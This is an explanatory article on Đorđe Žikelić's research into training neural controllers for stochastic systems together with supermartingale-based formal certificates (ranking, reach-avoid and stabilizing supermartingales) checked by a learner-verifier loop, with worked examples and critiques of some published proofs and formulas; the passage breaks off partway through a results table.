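# Đorđe Žikelić's research on learning controllers together with formal certificates

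## What problem does the program address, and why does it use supermartingales?

Đorđe Žikelić is a computer scientist who works on formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program or machine behaves as specified. He studied mathematics at Cambridge, completed his PhD at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) in 2023 and has been an assistant professor in Singapore since January 2024, according to his CV on Singapore Management University's website. One line of his research concerns controllers, which are rules, here usually neural networks, that map a machine's current state to an action. The aim is to train such a network together with a proof that it does its job even when the machine is subject to random disturbances.

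Žikelić and Mathias Lechner are equal first authors on four of the papers, and Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger are co-authors throughout. Chatterjee and Petr Novotný supervised Žikelić's doctorate. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Automated Verification and Control of Infinite State Stochastic Systems* (2023), Žikelić says that Lechner influenced his development as a researcher more than any other collaborator.

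The thesis also lists "AI safety" among his main interests. In his *Research Statement* (2025), Žikelić gives the goal as "guaranteed safe AI-enabled autonomy", in which deep learning provides controllers for hard problems and formal methods provide the guarantee. SCAI (2025), the Singapore Conference on AI, lists him as a contributor. His writing on control uses "safety" fairly narrowly, to mean that the controller satisfies a written specification in a modelled system.

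### The system and its specification

The model is a stochastic system in discrete time:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), with u(t) = π(x(t)).

Here x(t) is the state at step t (the position and speed of a car, say), π is the controller, u(t) is the action it picks, and w(t) is a random disturbance drawn at each step from a known probability distribution d. The function f computes the next state from x(t), u(t) and w(t). Engineers usually infer f from data, so it only approximates the real machine. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason for including the disturbance.

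The assumptions on the system are mild. The set of states must be closed and bounded, and f must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. The function f need not be linear or polynomial.

Once the controller is fixed, each starting state determines a probability distribution over trajectories, the infinite sequences of states that may follow. The user supplies a set of initial states, a specification of which trajectories are good, and a threshold p between 0 and 1. The task is to find a controller such that, from every initial state, the trajectory is good with probability at least p over an infinite time horizon.

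A self-driving car illustrates the four specifications that matter here:

- **Reachability:** the car arrives at its destination at some point.
- **Safety:** the car never leaves its permitted lanes.
- **Reach-avoidance:** the car arrives, and does not leave its lanes before it arrives. What happens after arrival does not count.
- **Stability:** from any state, including one outside the lane, the car gets back into the lane and eventually stays there for good. The papers ask for this with probability 1.

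### Why other methods fall short

Neural controllers are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which the controller learns by trial and error to collect reward. Constrained reinforcement learning, a variant designed for safety, adds a cost and requires the expected cost to stay below a limit. Žikelić and his co-authors object that a constraint on an average allows individual violations. However, if the cost is 1 for a run that ever enters the unsafe set and 0 for any other run, the expected cost is the probability of a violation, so limiting it is equivalent to setting a threshold p. But as Chatterjee and colleagues point out, these algorithms do not formally guarantee that the controller they return respects the limit.

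Sampling, which means running the controller many times and counting failures, gives only statistical estimates. Every run also has to end, so no number of runs covers an unlimited future. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, add that a 99.9% guarantee is too weak for a car that will be sold in the millions. A 0.1% failure rate would indeed affect a thousand of every million cars. But the same objection applies equally to Žikelić's own later certificates, which prove a probability below 1 whenever there is an unsafe set to avoid, so the finite length of runs is the better argument against sampling.

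A third approach replaces the continuous system with a finite one. It divides the state space into cells, solves the control problem on the cells with well-understood algorithms, and applies the solution to the original system. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues explain in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) that each time step adds approximation error, so the finite model has to grow with the time horizon. Most such methods therefore fix a finite horizon in advance. Žikelić's thesis cites recent exceptions that handle unlimited time when the dynamics have a special form or when the controller chooses from finitely many actions.

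The program most closely resembles methods that train a neural controller together with a neural certificate. A certificate is a function on states that proves a property if it meets a few conditions, which a computer can check state by state. Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao published one such method in 2019, and Alessandro Abate and colleagues published another in 2021. Both methods assume that the system has no randomness.

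In a 2025 talk, *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy* (2025), Žikelić sets out five requirements that a method should meet together:

1. full automation;
2. general continuous systems, where classical automated methods handle only polynomial ones;
3. hard formal guarantees, where testing gives soft ones;
4. a long or even infinite time horizon;
5. an account of randomness in the environment.

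A formal guarantee needs a model, and the model may be wrong, so the method includes the uncertainty in the model as noise with distribution d. The guarantee therefore depends on how well d describes the real disturbances. If a car meets stronger gusts than d allows for, the proof no longer applies.

### Why a fall on average

For systems without noise, control theory has long had a suitable certificate, the Lyapunov function. It assigns each state a nonnegative number that falls at every step until the system reaches the target. Because this number never rises, a system that starts in a "level set", such as all states with a value of at most 5, can never leave it. Checking single steps therefore yields a conclusion about all future time.

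Random noise can make it impossible to find a Lyapunov function. Suppose a car is one step from the middle of its lane, and the edge of the lane is three steps from the middle. Each second, the controller moves the car one step inwards with probability 3/4, and a gust pushes it one step outwards with probability 1/4. The run ends when the car reaches the middle. A gust can take the car from position 1 to position 2, and the controller can take it back. A Lyapunov function would have to decrease on both moves, which is impossible. But the car's distance from the middle still falls by half a step per second on average.

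Probability theory has a name for quantities of this kind. A supermartingale is a random process X(0), X(1), X(2), … whose expected next value, given its past, is never above its present value:

E[X(t+1) | the past up to t] ≤ X(t).

Žikelić's certificates rest on two classical facts about supermartingales that never go below zero.

- **Convergence.** With probability 1, the process settles towards some finite value.
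- **The level bound.** For any level L > 0, the probability that the process *ever* reaches L is at most E[X(0)]/L.

To prove the level bound, we freeze the process when it first reaches L. The frozen process is still a supermartingale, so its expected value never exceeds E[X(0)]. Every run that reaches L has a value of at least L when frozen, so L times the probability of reaching L is at most E[X(0)]. The bound does not depend on time, so it holds whether a car drives for an hour or forever.

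The car's distance from the middle is a nonnegative supermartingale, so it must settle. Until the car reaches the middle, it moves a whole step every second, so the distance can settle only at the middle, and the car gets there with probability 1. The distance starts at 1 and the edge is at 3, so by the level bound the car touches the edge with probability at most 1/3.

A different certificate gives a much better bound for the same car and controller. It assigns position k the value 3^k − 1, so positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the values 0, 2, 8 and 26. The average next value now equals the present one (from position 2 it is 1/4 · 26 + 3/4 · 2 = 8), which the definition permits. The bound becomes 2/26, or 1/13, and this is the exact probability. For a real system nobody can guess the best function by hand, which is a good reason to search for one by training a neural network.

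In general, let V be a function on states. Its value along a trajectory is a supermartingale if, at every state, the average of V after one step is no higher than its current value. This condition can be checked state by state, which is why the talk describes a certificate as "a locally checkable witness of correctness". The two facts extend this one-step check to unlimited time.

### Where the idea came from

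In the 1960s, Harold Kushner studied the stability of random systems with stochastic Lyapunov functions, which fall on average. His conditions are easier to use in proofs by hand than in machine learning, because the function must equal exactly zero everywhere in the target region, which is hard to impose on a trained network. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) drops this condition and instead requires the function to fall on average by at least a fixed amount outside the target.

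Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas introduced stochastic barrier functions in 2004 to prove safety. Such a function is low on the initial states and high on the unsafe ones, and its value does not rise on average as the system runs. These two levels therefore limit the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. They also automated the search for such functions, but only for polynomials.

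The third source, from outside control theory, is work on probabilistic programs, which are ordinary programs that can also draw random numbers. In 2013, Aleksandar Chakarov and Sriram Sankaranarayanan used ranking supermartingales (RSMs) to prove that a given program is certain to stop. An RSM is a nonnegative function of the program's state whose value falls on average by at least a fixed amount at each step until the program ends. A program that stops has reached a target set of states, so the same method can be applied to a car that has to reach its destination.

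Žikelić worked on probabilistic programs before he turned to control. An internship at ISTA before his doctorate led to a 2017 paper with Chatterjee and Novotný on programs that stop only with some probability. The paper centers on stochastic invariants, which are sets of states that the program leaves with at most a stated probability. In his research statement, Žikelić describes splitting the problem into two separate proofs, one that the system reaches its goal with probability 1 and one that it stays safe with probability p. His later certificates for controllers use the same split.

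### The papers from 2021 to 2023

The first learned certificate in the series did not use supermartingales. It appeared in the 2021 paper on Bayesian neural networks, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The controller in that paper is a Bayesian neural network, which draws its weights from a probability distribution to represent uncertainty about its output. The controller is therefore random, while the system it controls is deterministic. If the weights follow a bell curve, they can take any value, however unlikely, so an unsafe action is typically possible too. Lechner and colleagues conclude that such controllers are usually unsafe by default.

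Their remedy is to put an interval of half-width ε around the mean of each weight, discard any draw that falls outside, and prove that *every* trajectory is safe as long as the weights stay in these intervals. The certificate is a set of states that includes every initial state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave. A second, ordinary neural network learns which states belong to the set. A constraint solver then looks for violations, and any it finds are added to the training data.

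This approach traps the system in a set of states, as a Lyapunov function does. It works because the designer can discard unsuitable draws of the weights and then plan for the worst case among the rest. The designer has no such control over randomness from the environment, such as gusts of wind. When that randomness can push the system out of any useful trap, a proof has to use probabilities.

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues took that step in their December 2021 paper on RSMs, which appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in early 2022. Their method mainly certifies controllers that are already trained. In a May 2022 workshop paper, *Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues tested whether one algorithm can train the controller and certificate together. They found that it usually needs a reasonably good controller to start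 from.

Two new certificates came out in October 2022. The reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM), presented at AAAI in February 2023, covers reach-avoidance with a chosen probability. The stabilizing ranking supermartingale (sRSM) covers stability even where the system may temporarily leave the target region after reaching it. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022), by Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, introduced the sRSM and appeared at the verification conference ATVA in October 2023. The survey by Chatterjee and colleagues, an invited paper at the TACAS conference in April 2023, put RSMs, stochastic barrier functions and RASMs into one framework. At NeurIPS in December 2023, Žikelić, Lechner, Abhinav Verma, Chatterjee and Henzinger presented a method that assembles the controller for a long task from separately certified parts.

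## What does each kind of certificate prove?

A short random walk is enough to compare the four certificates. A token starts at position 1 and moves along the positions 0 to 10, where 0 is the target and 10 is unsafe. At each time step it moves down one position with probability 3/4 and up one with probability 1/4, except that at 10 it stays put instead of moving up. These probabilities already include the controller's effect, so we only need to choose a function V on the positions and see what it proves.

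### Ranking supermartingales (RSMs)

An RSM for a target set is a continuous function V on the states with two properties:

- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state x.
- For some fixed ε > 0, the average of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε, at every state x outside the target.

For the walk, V(x) = x is an RSM with ε = 0.5. From any position between 1 and 9, the average next value is 3/4 · (x − 1) + 1/4 · (x + 1) = x − 0.5. From 10, it is 9.25, a fall of 0.75.

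Let T be the number of steps until the system reaches the target. Lechner and colleagues prove that the expected value of T is at most V(x(0))/ε. To see why, freeze V when the run enters the target. A run that is still outside after t steps loses at least ε on average in the next step, so that step lowers the overall average by at least ε · P(T > t). After n steps,

0 ≤ E[V after n steps] ≤ V(x(0)) − ε · (P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > n − 1)).

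The sum in brackets is therefore at most V(x(0))/ε, however large n is. As n grows, the sum approaches the expected value of T, because a run that takes k steps counts once in each of the first k terms. Since this expected value is finite, the system arrives with probability 1. From position 1, the bound is 1/0.5 = 2 steps, and the true average is only just below that.

The proof only requires V to be nonnegative in the target, so an RSM does not have to be exactly zero there, as a stochastic Lyapunov function does. But every expected decrease of an RSM must be at least ε, while those of a Lyapunov function can be arbitrarily small.

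Because the certificate need not be zero in the target, it is also easier to train. A neural network on a closed and bounded set of states has some lowest value −m, and adding m to its output makes it nonnegative without changing the differences between its values. Training therefore only has to achieve the expected decrease condition. Adding m weakens the time bound to (V(x(0)) + m)/ε. The same shift would not work for a Lyapunov function, which must be zero in the target.

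### How long can the system take?

An average of two steps does not rule out an occasional long delay. The simplest bound on delays comes from Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity with average a is at least t with probability at most a/t:

P(T ≥ t) ≤ V(x(0)) / (ε · t).

For the walk, a delay of 100 steps or more has probability at most 2%.

Lechner and colleagues also give a bound that shrinks exponentially with t. It requires a limit C on how much V can change in one step. Consider the sum of V and ε times the number of steps taken before arrival. This sum is still a supermartingale, and it changes by at most C + ε per step. If the system has not arrived after t steps, the sum has climbed from V(x(0)) to at least εt. Azuma's inequality, a standard result on supermartingales with limited steps, shows that such a climb is unlikely:

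P(T ≥ t) ≤ exp(ε · V(x(0)) / (C + ε)²) · exp(−t · ε² / (2(C + ε)²)).

With C = 1, the bound is about 0.5% for 100 steps. For 200 steps it is about 1 in 54,000, while Markov's inequality gives 1 in 100. Markov's inequality is better for short delays. At 10 steps it gives 20%, while the bound with C = 1 gives 72%.

The published formula needs a small correction because it uses c, the largest distance the state can move in one step, instead of C. The proof requires a limit on the change in V, which can be as large as c times V's Lipschitz constant. The two limits agree for V(x) = x, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. But V(x) = 10x with ε = 5 is an equally valid RSM for the same walk, and for this V the uncorrected formula would give an exponential rate about six times as high, which is faster than the walk's true rate.

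### Stabilizing ranking supermartingales (sRSMs)

A ranking supermartingale (RSM) proves that the system reaches the stable region, but stability also requires the system to stay there. Lechner and colleagues assumed that the system cannot leave the region once it has entered, so an RSM is enough to prove stability.

*Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* objects to this assumption with the example of a pendulum that a controller must balance upright. Small disturbances keep pushing the pendulum away, so assuming that it stays upright means assuming that a balancing controller already exists. The paper also points out that staying is harder to prove than arriving, because a finite part of a run can confirm that the system has arrived but not that it will stay forever.

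The sRSM was meant to remove the assumption. Let Δ be the farthest that the system can move in one step, and let L_V be the Lipschitz constant of V. Then V is an sRSM for a region if there are positive numbers M, ε and δ such that:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. Wherever V(x) ≥ M, V falls by at least ε on average in one step.
3. Outside the region, V(x) ≥ M + L_V · Δ + δ.

Call the states with V(x) ≤ M the core. By the third condition, the core lies inside the region with some margin around it. The paper's argument then has three steps:

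- By the RSM proof, with the core as the target, the system reaches the core with probability 1 from any state.
- One step out of the core can raise V to at most M + L_V · Δ. To leave the region, V would have to climb to M + L_V · Δ + δ while it tends to fall. By the level bound on supermartingales, it does so before the system returns to the core with probability at most q = (M + L_V · Δ)/(M + L_V · Δ + δ), which is less than 1.
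- The system always returns to the core, so it leaves the region N times with probability at most q^N. This goes to 0 as N grows, so the system eventually stays in the region.

The last step does not follow, because the bound q applies only to a single excursion from the core. If the system returns to the core without having left the region, it can leave the core again, repeatedly, and each excursion brings a new chance of leaving the region. None of the three conditions constrains V inside the core.

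The walk becomes a counterexample if the token moves up from 0 with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays there. Let V(x) = x, M = 1 and δ = 1, and let the region be {0, 1, 2}. V falls by at least 0.5 on average from every position from 1 upwards, and it is at least 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 outside the region, so all three conditions hold. But the token keeps leaving the region forever, and in the long run it spends about one step in 27 outside. The same happens if the token can occupy any point between 0 and 10 and the region is every point below 3.

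The theorem is therefore false as stated, and so is the paper's bound on the expected total time outside the region:

V(x(0))/ε + (M + L_V · Δ)(Γ + L_V · Δ)/(δ · ε),

where Γ is the highest value of V in the region. For this walk the formula gives 14 steps, while the true number is infinite. What the conditions do prove is that the system reaches the core from anywhere and always comes back to it.

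Both results hold if V also never rises on average inside the core. The level bound then covers the whole future after the system enters the core, not just one excursion, so the argument with q^N works. But this condition is demanding because V cannot fall below its lowest value. If it also cannot rise on average from there, the system must stay among the states with that value forever. In effect, the repair still assumes a set that the system cannot leave, although this set can be much smaller than the region. The paper illustrates sRSMs with a one-dimensional system in which every state is reachable from every other, so the repaired certificate cannot exist for that system.

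### Reach-avoid supermartingales (RASMs)

An RSM also doesn't prove that the system stays safe on the way to the target. The walk is certain to reach 0, but a few runs touch the unsafe position 10 first. The RASM of Žikelić and colleagues gives an upper bound on the probability of such runs.

Choose a threshold p below 1 and write λ for 1/(1 − p), so that p = 0.9 gives λ = 10. A continuous function V is a RASM if it meets four conditions:

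1. **Nonnegativity:** V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. **Initial condition:** V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
3. **Safety condition:** V(x) ≥ λ at every unsafe state.
4. **Expected decrease condition:** for some fixed ε > 0, V falls by at least ε on average in one step from every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ λ.

The theorem is that, from every initial state, the system has probability at least p of reaching the target without entering the unsafe set. The proof uses the fact that V tends to fall, but would have to grow at least λ-fold for the system to get from an initial state to an unsafe one.

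1. Follow V along a run until the run reaches either the target or a state where V is at least λ. If V reaches λ, set the process to λ from then on. If the run reaches the target while V is still below λ, set it to 0 from then on.
2. This process is a nonnegative supermartingale. Before it stops, V falls by at least ε on average, and replacing the final value of V with 0 or λ can only lower it. After it stops, it is constant.
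3. The process stops with probability 1. The RSM proof applies, with "the process has stopped" in place of "the system has reached the target", and gives an expected time of at most V(x(0))/ε. (The paper's appendix leaves out the division by ε.)
4. The process starts at 1 or less, so by the level bound it ever reaches λ with probability at most 1/λ = 1 − p.
5. With probability at least p, the process therefore ends at 0. In such a run the system reached the target while V stayed below λ. Every unsafe state has a value of at least λ, so the system did not enter one.

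The proof treats every state with V(x) ≥ λ as a failure, even if the state is safe and the system could still recover. The true probability of success can therefore be well above p.

Two older certificates are special cases of the RASM. If there is no unsafe set, the safety condition disappears, and requiring the expected decrease everywhere outside the target turns the RASM into an RSM, which proves arrival with probability 1. If there is no target and ε = 0, the RASM becomes a stochastic barrier function, which proves only safety. In this case ε must be 0 because a nonnegative function cannot keep falling by a fixed amount forever. A positive ε would force the function to reach λ on every run, which contradicts the level bound. When there is a target, ε must be positive, because otherwise a car that parks safely halfway would satisfy the conditions.

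The theory excludes p = 1 when there is an unsafe set, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite and V would need an infinite value at every unsafe state. This is a limit of the certificate, since a controller may well avoid the unsafe set with certainty, for example if the disturbances are too small to push the system there. The natural certificate for that case would be a set that the system cannot leave.

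### The choice of function matters

As in the car example, the guarantee depends heavily on the choice of V. The function V(x) = x equals 1 at the start and 10 at the unsafe position, so λ = 10 and the certified probability is 0.9.

The function V(x) = 2^(x−1) also equals 1 at the start, but it reaches 512 at position 10. From positions 1 to 9, its average next value is 3/4 · 2^(x−2) + 1/4 · 2^x = 7/8 · 2^(x−1). V falls by an eighth of its value on average, and since V is at least 1 at these positions, the average decrease is at least 1/8. From position 10, the decrease is larger. The certified probability is now 1 − 1/512, or about 0.998.

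The exact probability is 1 − 1/29,524, or about 0.99997. The failure probability is therefore 1 in 29,524, while the first function gives an upper bound of 1 in 10 and the second gives 1 in 512. RASMs can give bounds as close to the exact value as we like in this example, because the functions V(x) = (b^x − 1)/(b − 1) are all valid for b between 1 and 3, and their bounds approach the exact value as b approaches 3. At b = 3 the average fall is zero, which the expected decrease condition forbids.

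A low certified probability may result from a poor certificate rather than a dangerous controller, and an engineer who saw only a certified probability of 0.9 could not tell which.

### Multiplicative RASMs

A better theorem can also improve the guarantee while V stays the same. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) obtained the high probabilities it needed for the separate parts of a long task by measuring the fall in V as a proportion.

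A multiplicative RASM meets the first three conditions of a RASM and two others. V must be at least some δ > 0 outside the target. At every state x outside the target where V(x) ≤ λ, the average of V after one step must be at most γ · V(x), for some fixed γ between 0 and 1.

The two definitions cover the same functions. If V falls by at least ε from a value of at most λ, it loses at least the fraction ε/λ, so γ = 1 − ε/λ works. V is also at least ε there, since otherwise its average would become negative. Conversely, a function that loses the fraction 1 − γ from a value of at least δ falls by at least (1 − γ) · δ. Any RASM that an existing algorithm finds therefore qualifies for the new bound, which is

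P(reach the target and avoid the unsafe set) ≥ 1 − γ^N/λ, where N = ⌊(λ − 1)/(L_V · Δ)⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down. V takes at least N steps to rise from 1 to λ, because it can rise by at most L_V · Δ per step.

The extra factor arises because V tends to shrink in the meantime. Dividing V by γ^t at each step t gives a new process that is still a supermartingale until the run stops, because the division exactly offsets the required shrinkage. V takes at least N steps to reach λ, so by then the new process is at least λ/γ^N. The new process starts at 1 or less, so by the argument behind the level bound, V reaches λ with probability at most γ^N/λ.

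If V(x) = x, then γ = 1 − 0.5/10 = 0.95 and N = 9. Since 0.95^9 is about 0.63, the certified probability rises from 0.9 to about 0.937. This new bound holds for unlimited time. Exponential stochastic barrier functions, an earlier kind of certificate, also use a proportional fall, but their advantage depends on a fixed time horizon and disappears as the horizon grows.

Žikelić and colleagues describe the improvement as exponential in λ, which is too optimistic. In their example, γ = 0.99, L_V = 5 and Δ = 0.1, and at λ = 100 the bound rises from 0.99 to 0.99866. These numbers are incompatible because V can change by at most 5 · 0.1 = 0.5 in one step, but γ = 0.99 requires an average fall of about 1 where V is close to 100. The best possible γ is 0.995, which gives a bound of about 0.996.

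The same reasoning limits the gain in general. V normally takes the value λ somewhere outside the target, between the initial states and the unsafe ones. When it does, (1 − γ) · λ is at most L_V · Δ, so γ is greater than 1 − 1/N. If N is at least 2, γ^N is then greater than 1/4, so the new bound reduces the certified failure probability by less than a factor of four.

The limit arises because the formula uses the steepest slope of V to count the steps. The function 2^(x−1) is so steep near position 10 that N is only 1, and the bound on the failure probability improves only from 1 in 512 to 1 in 585. But the token needs at least nine steps to get from 1 to 10, and the proof works with any correct lower bound on the number of steps. With nine steps and γ = 7/8, the same function certifies a failure probability of at most about 1 in 1,700.

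## How are a controller and its certificate learned and checked together?

Training alone cannot prove that a network is a valid certificate. Žikelić's papers therefore use a learner, which trains the controller and the certificate, and a verifier, which proves the certificate valid or returns counterexamples for further training. A badly trained network may waste time but cannot lead to a false guarantee, because every guarantee comes from the verifier. Chang, Roohi and Gao had already used such a loop for systems without noise. Noise makes verification harder because the expected decrease condition involves an average over all possible disturbances.

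### The algorithm

The user supplies the system, the initial, target and unsafe sets, and the threshold p. The reach-avoid algorithm of Žikelić and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. Pre-train the controller with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward is 1 in the target set, −1 in the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere.
2. Lay a grid over the states. Its mesh τ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point.
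3. Train the certificate V on the grid points.
4. Run the verifier. If every condition holds, return the controller with its guarantee.
5. Otherwise, add the counterexamples to the training data, train both networks, refine the grid and go back to step 4.

If time runs out, the algorithm returns "Unknown". This result is not evidence that the controller is unsafe, because the grid may have been too coarse or the learner may have missed a certificate that exists.

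The learner minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the networks violate the conditions. Nonnegativity needs no term, because the last layer of V can only output positive numbers. The other three conditions each have one, with λ = 1/(1 − p) as before:

- The initial term is the largest amount by which V exceeds 1 at an initial state in the training data.
- The safety term is the largest amount by which V falls short of λ at an unsafe state in the training data.
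- The decrease term samples N next states from each training point x outside the target. It charges max(0, average of V over the samples − V(x) + τK) and averages these charges over the points.

The margin τK makes up for the gaps between grid points, as explained below. Suppose τK is 0.15, V(x) is 3 and the sampled average is 2.95. V falls by only 0.05 at x, so the penalty is 0.10. The controller's action determines the next states, so training can reduce the loss by changing either V or the controller.

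Two more terms help the verifier. One penalizes large Lipschitz constants in either network, which keeps K small. The other favors a V whose lowest point is inside the target.

### Why sampling is not enough

Sampled averages are good enough for training, but they cannot prove the expected decrease condition. For example, a gust that occurs with probability 1 in 1,000 and raises V by 2,000 adds 2 to the expected value of V, but a sample of 16 next states misses it more than 98% of the time. A larger sample makes this error less likely but cannot rule it out.

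Lechner and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on the average. They divide the space of disturbances into cells and, for each cell, find a number that V cannot exceed after any disturbance in that cell. They then multiply each number by the probability of its cell and add the results to get the bound.

For example, let V after one step be 2 + w, where the noise w lies between −1 and 1 and has a triangular distribution that peaks at 0. The true average of V is then 2. If the range of w is split into four cells of equal width, their probabilities are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and the highest values of V in them are 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. The bound is therefore 2.25, and with eight equal cells it falls to 2.125.

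The verifier bounds a neural network's highest value in a cell using interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, then a − b lies between −1 and 1. The verifier passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. The resulting range can be too wide (if a and b are always equal, a − b is exactly 0), but it never leaves out a possible value. Narrower input ranges usually give tighter results.

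Lechner and colleagues tested the bound at 100 random states of a pendulum, comparing it with the average over 1,000 sampled next states. The bound was close to the sampled average even with a modest number of cells, and it got closer as they added more.

The formula printed in their paper multiplies by the volume of the largest cell instead of by each cell's probability, an error that the later papers repeat. For noise spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, the formula would give about a tenth of the true average, so an invalid certificate could pass. But the pendulum test suggests that the software weights the cells correctly, and the main text of the reach-avoid paper describes probability weights.

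The verifier also uses interval arithmetic to check the initial and safety conditions. It checks that V cannot exceed 1 in any grid cell that touches the initial set, and that V cannot be below λ in any cell that touches the unsafe set.

### From grid points to every state

The verifier checks the expected decrease only at grid points, but the decrease must hold at every state outside the target where V is at most λ. Lipschitz constants let the verifier extend the check from a grid point g to any such state x at most τ away. L_f, L_π and L_V denote the constants of the system, the controller and the certificate.

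- V(x) is at least V(g) − τ · L_V.
- The controller's actions at x and g differ by at most τ · L_π, so state and action together differ by at most τ · (L_π + 1).
- Under the same disturbance, the next states therefore differ by at most τ · L_f · (L_π + 1), and their values of V by at most τ · L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1).

The average fall of V at x is therefore smaller than the fall at g by at most τK, where

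K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

If V falls by more than τK at every relevant grid point, it falls at every relevant state. The grid is finite, so the surplus over τK has a minimum, which serves as the ε in the certificate's definition.

With L_f = L_π = 1, L_V = 5 and τ = 0.01, K is 5 · (1 · 2 + 1) = 15, so V must fall by more than 0.15 per step at each grid point. A function that falls by 0.1 everywhere is a valid certificate, but the verifier rejects it. With τ = 0.005, the requirement drops to 0.075, and the same function can pass. A counterexample may therefore result from a coarse grid rather than a real violation, so the algorithm refines the grid as well as retraining the networks.

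Lechner and colleagues also tried refining the grid locally, by splitting only the cells that fail. They did this only when V fell at every grid point but by too little at some of them. Local refinement reduced the total time for a pendulum from 2,020 to 176 seconds, but increased it for their other system from 559 to 3,007 seconds.

### What the method assumes

The proof requires a closed and bounded state space that the system never leaves, a known function f, and a value for L_f, which the user must supply. The noise must either be bounded or consist of independent one-dimensional variables, which the verifier can convert into bounded ones.

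The algorithm computes the Lipschitz constants L_π and L_V itself. For each layer, it finds the largest total change in the outputs per unit of change in a single input, then multiplies the results across layers. The product is a valid Lipschitz constant but often larger than necessary, because it assumes that every layer amplifies a change by the maximum possible amount.

Continuity on a closed and bounded set does not imply Lipschitz continuity, although Žikelić and colleagues infer one from the other for f, the controller and V. The square root, for example, is continuous from 0 to 1 but has no Lipschitz constant there, because its slope grows without limit near 0. The mistake is harmless because the paper separately assumes that f is Lipschitz continuous, and the networks are Lipschitz continuous by construction.

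### The cost of the grid

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per axis, a system with two variables needs 10^4 points and one with six needs 10^12. At a million points per second, checking the two-variable system takes a hundredth of a second and checking the six-variable system takes more than 11 days, and the loop may repeat the check several times. The number of disturbance cells also grows exponentially with the number of noise variables.

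A higher threshold p also requires a finer grid. In the pendulum task of the reach-avoid paper, some initial and unsafe states are only 0.3 apart. A threshold of 92.1% means λ ≈ 12.7, so V must rise from at most 1 to at least 12.7 over that distance, and L_V is at least 39. V is at most 1 at the initial states and is never negative, so it can fall by at most 1 there. For initial states outside the target, τK must therefore be less than 1. With L_f = L_π = 1, the mesh must be below about 0.0085. A threshold of 99% would require a mesh of about 0.001 and about 70 times as many grid points.

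The computation required grows much more slowly with the size of the networks. According to *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, it grows only linearly with the size of the controller, so the method can handle networks as large as those typically used in reinforcement learning. The grid check also runs well on graphics processors.

### What the experiments certified

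All the experiments in these four papers use simulated systems with two state variables. Two of these systems recur, the "2D system" and the inverted pendulum. The 2D system is linear, except that it limits the controller's action to between −1 and 1. The pendulum's state variables are its angle and speed, and the controller applies a torque to keep it upright. Both systems include triangular noise.

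Lechner and colleagues trained a controller for each system with PPO, then left it unchanged and learned only an RSM. They verified the 2D system in 559 seconds and the pendulum in 176 seconds, using the faster of two refinement settings for each. The proofs show that each system reaches a small region around the origin with probability 1.

The reach-avoid paper added a third task. An agent starts at the left or right edge of a square and must reach the middle without hitting an obstacle at the top or bottom. Žikelić and his coauthors pre-trained each controller for 100 PPO iterations, tried several thresholds with a limit of three hours per run, and reported the highest probability they could verify.

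No earlier method gave the same guarantee for such systems, so Žikelić and his coauthors adapted their own RSM method as a baseline. The baseline trains V without a safety term, rescales it to be at most 1 on the initial states, and calculates a probability from V's lowest value on the unsafe set.

| Task | RASM | Adapted RSM |
|---|---|---|
| 2D system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
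| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | Failed |

The comparison shows that including safety in training helps. On the pendulum, the adapted RSM was only about 1.9 times as high on the unsafe set as on the initial states, while a RASM that certifies a probability of 92.1% must be at least 12.7 times as high. The comparison does not show how the method performs against one developed independently.

The RASM figures may also be slightly too high. The paper's appendix describes a final step that rescales V and uses V's lowest value on the unsafe set to compute a higher probability. But the verifier has checked the expected decrease only where V is below λ. If λ is 10 and V is at least 12 on the unsafe set, V might rise in expectation where it is between 10 and 12, so the proof can use only the level 10. The authors call the improvement slight, and the paper does not make clear whether the reported figures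 include it.

The sRSM experiments again used the 2D system and the pendulum, but did not assume that the system stays in the region once it arrives. With whichever of two versions of the loss was faster on each system, the algorithm took 3,660 seconds on the 2D system and 2,619 on the pendulum. Judging by the final meshes, each grid had about four million points.

The regions in these experiments covered about 97% of the state space for the 2D system and 98% for the pendulum, leaving out only two thin strips at the edges. Because of the gap in the sRSM theorem, the verified conditions do not prove that either system eventually stays in its region.

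### Does it help to train the controller too?

The algorithm can change the controller during the loop, but the controller may need little change after pre-training. In their 2022 workshop paper, Žikelić and colleagues tested this on the 2D system, with an RSM as the certificate, by varying the amount of pre-training and running each setting with ten random seeds. The table shows how many of the ten runs in each setting ended with a valid certificate.

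| PPO iterations | Controller fixed | Controller trained further |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 |
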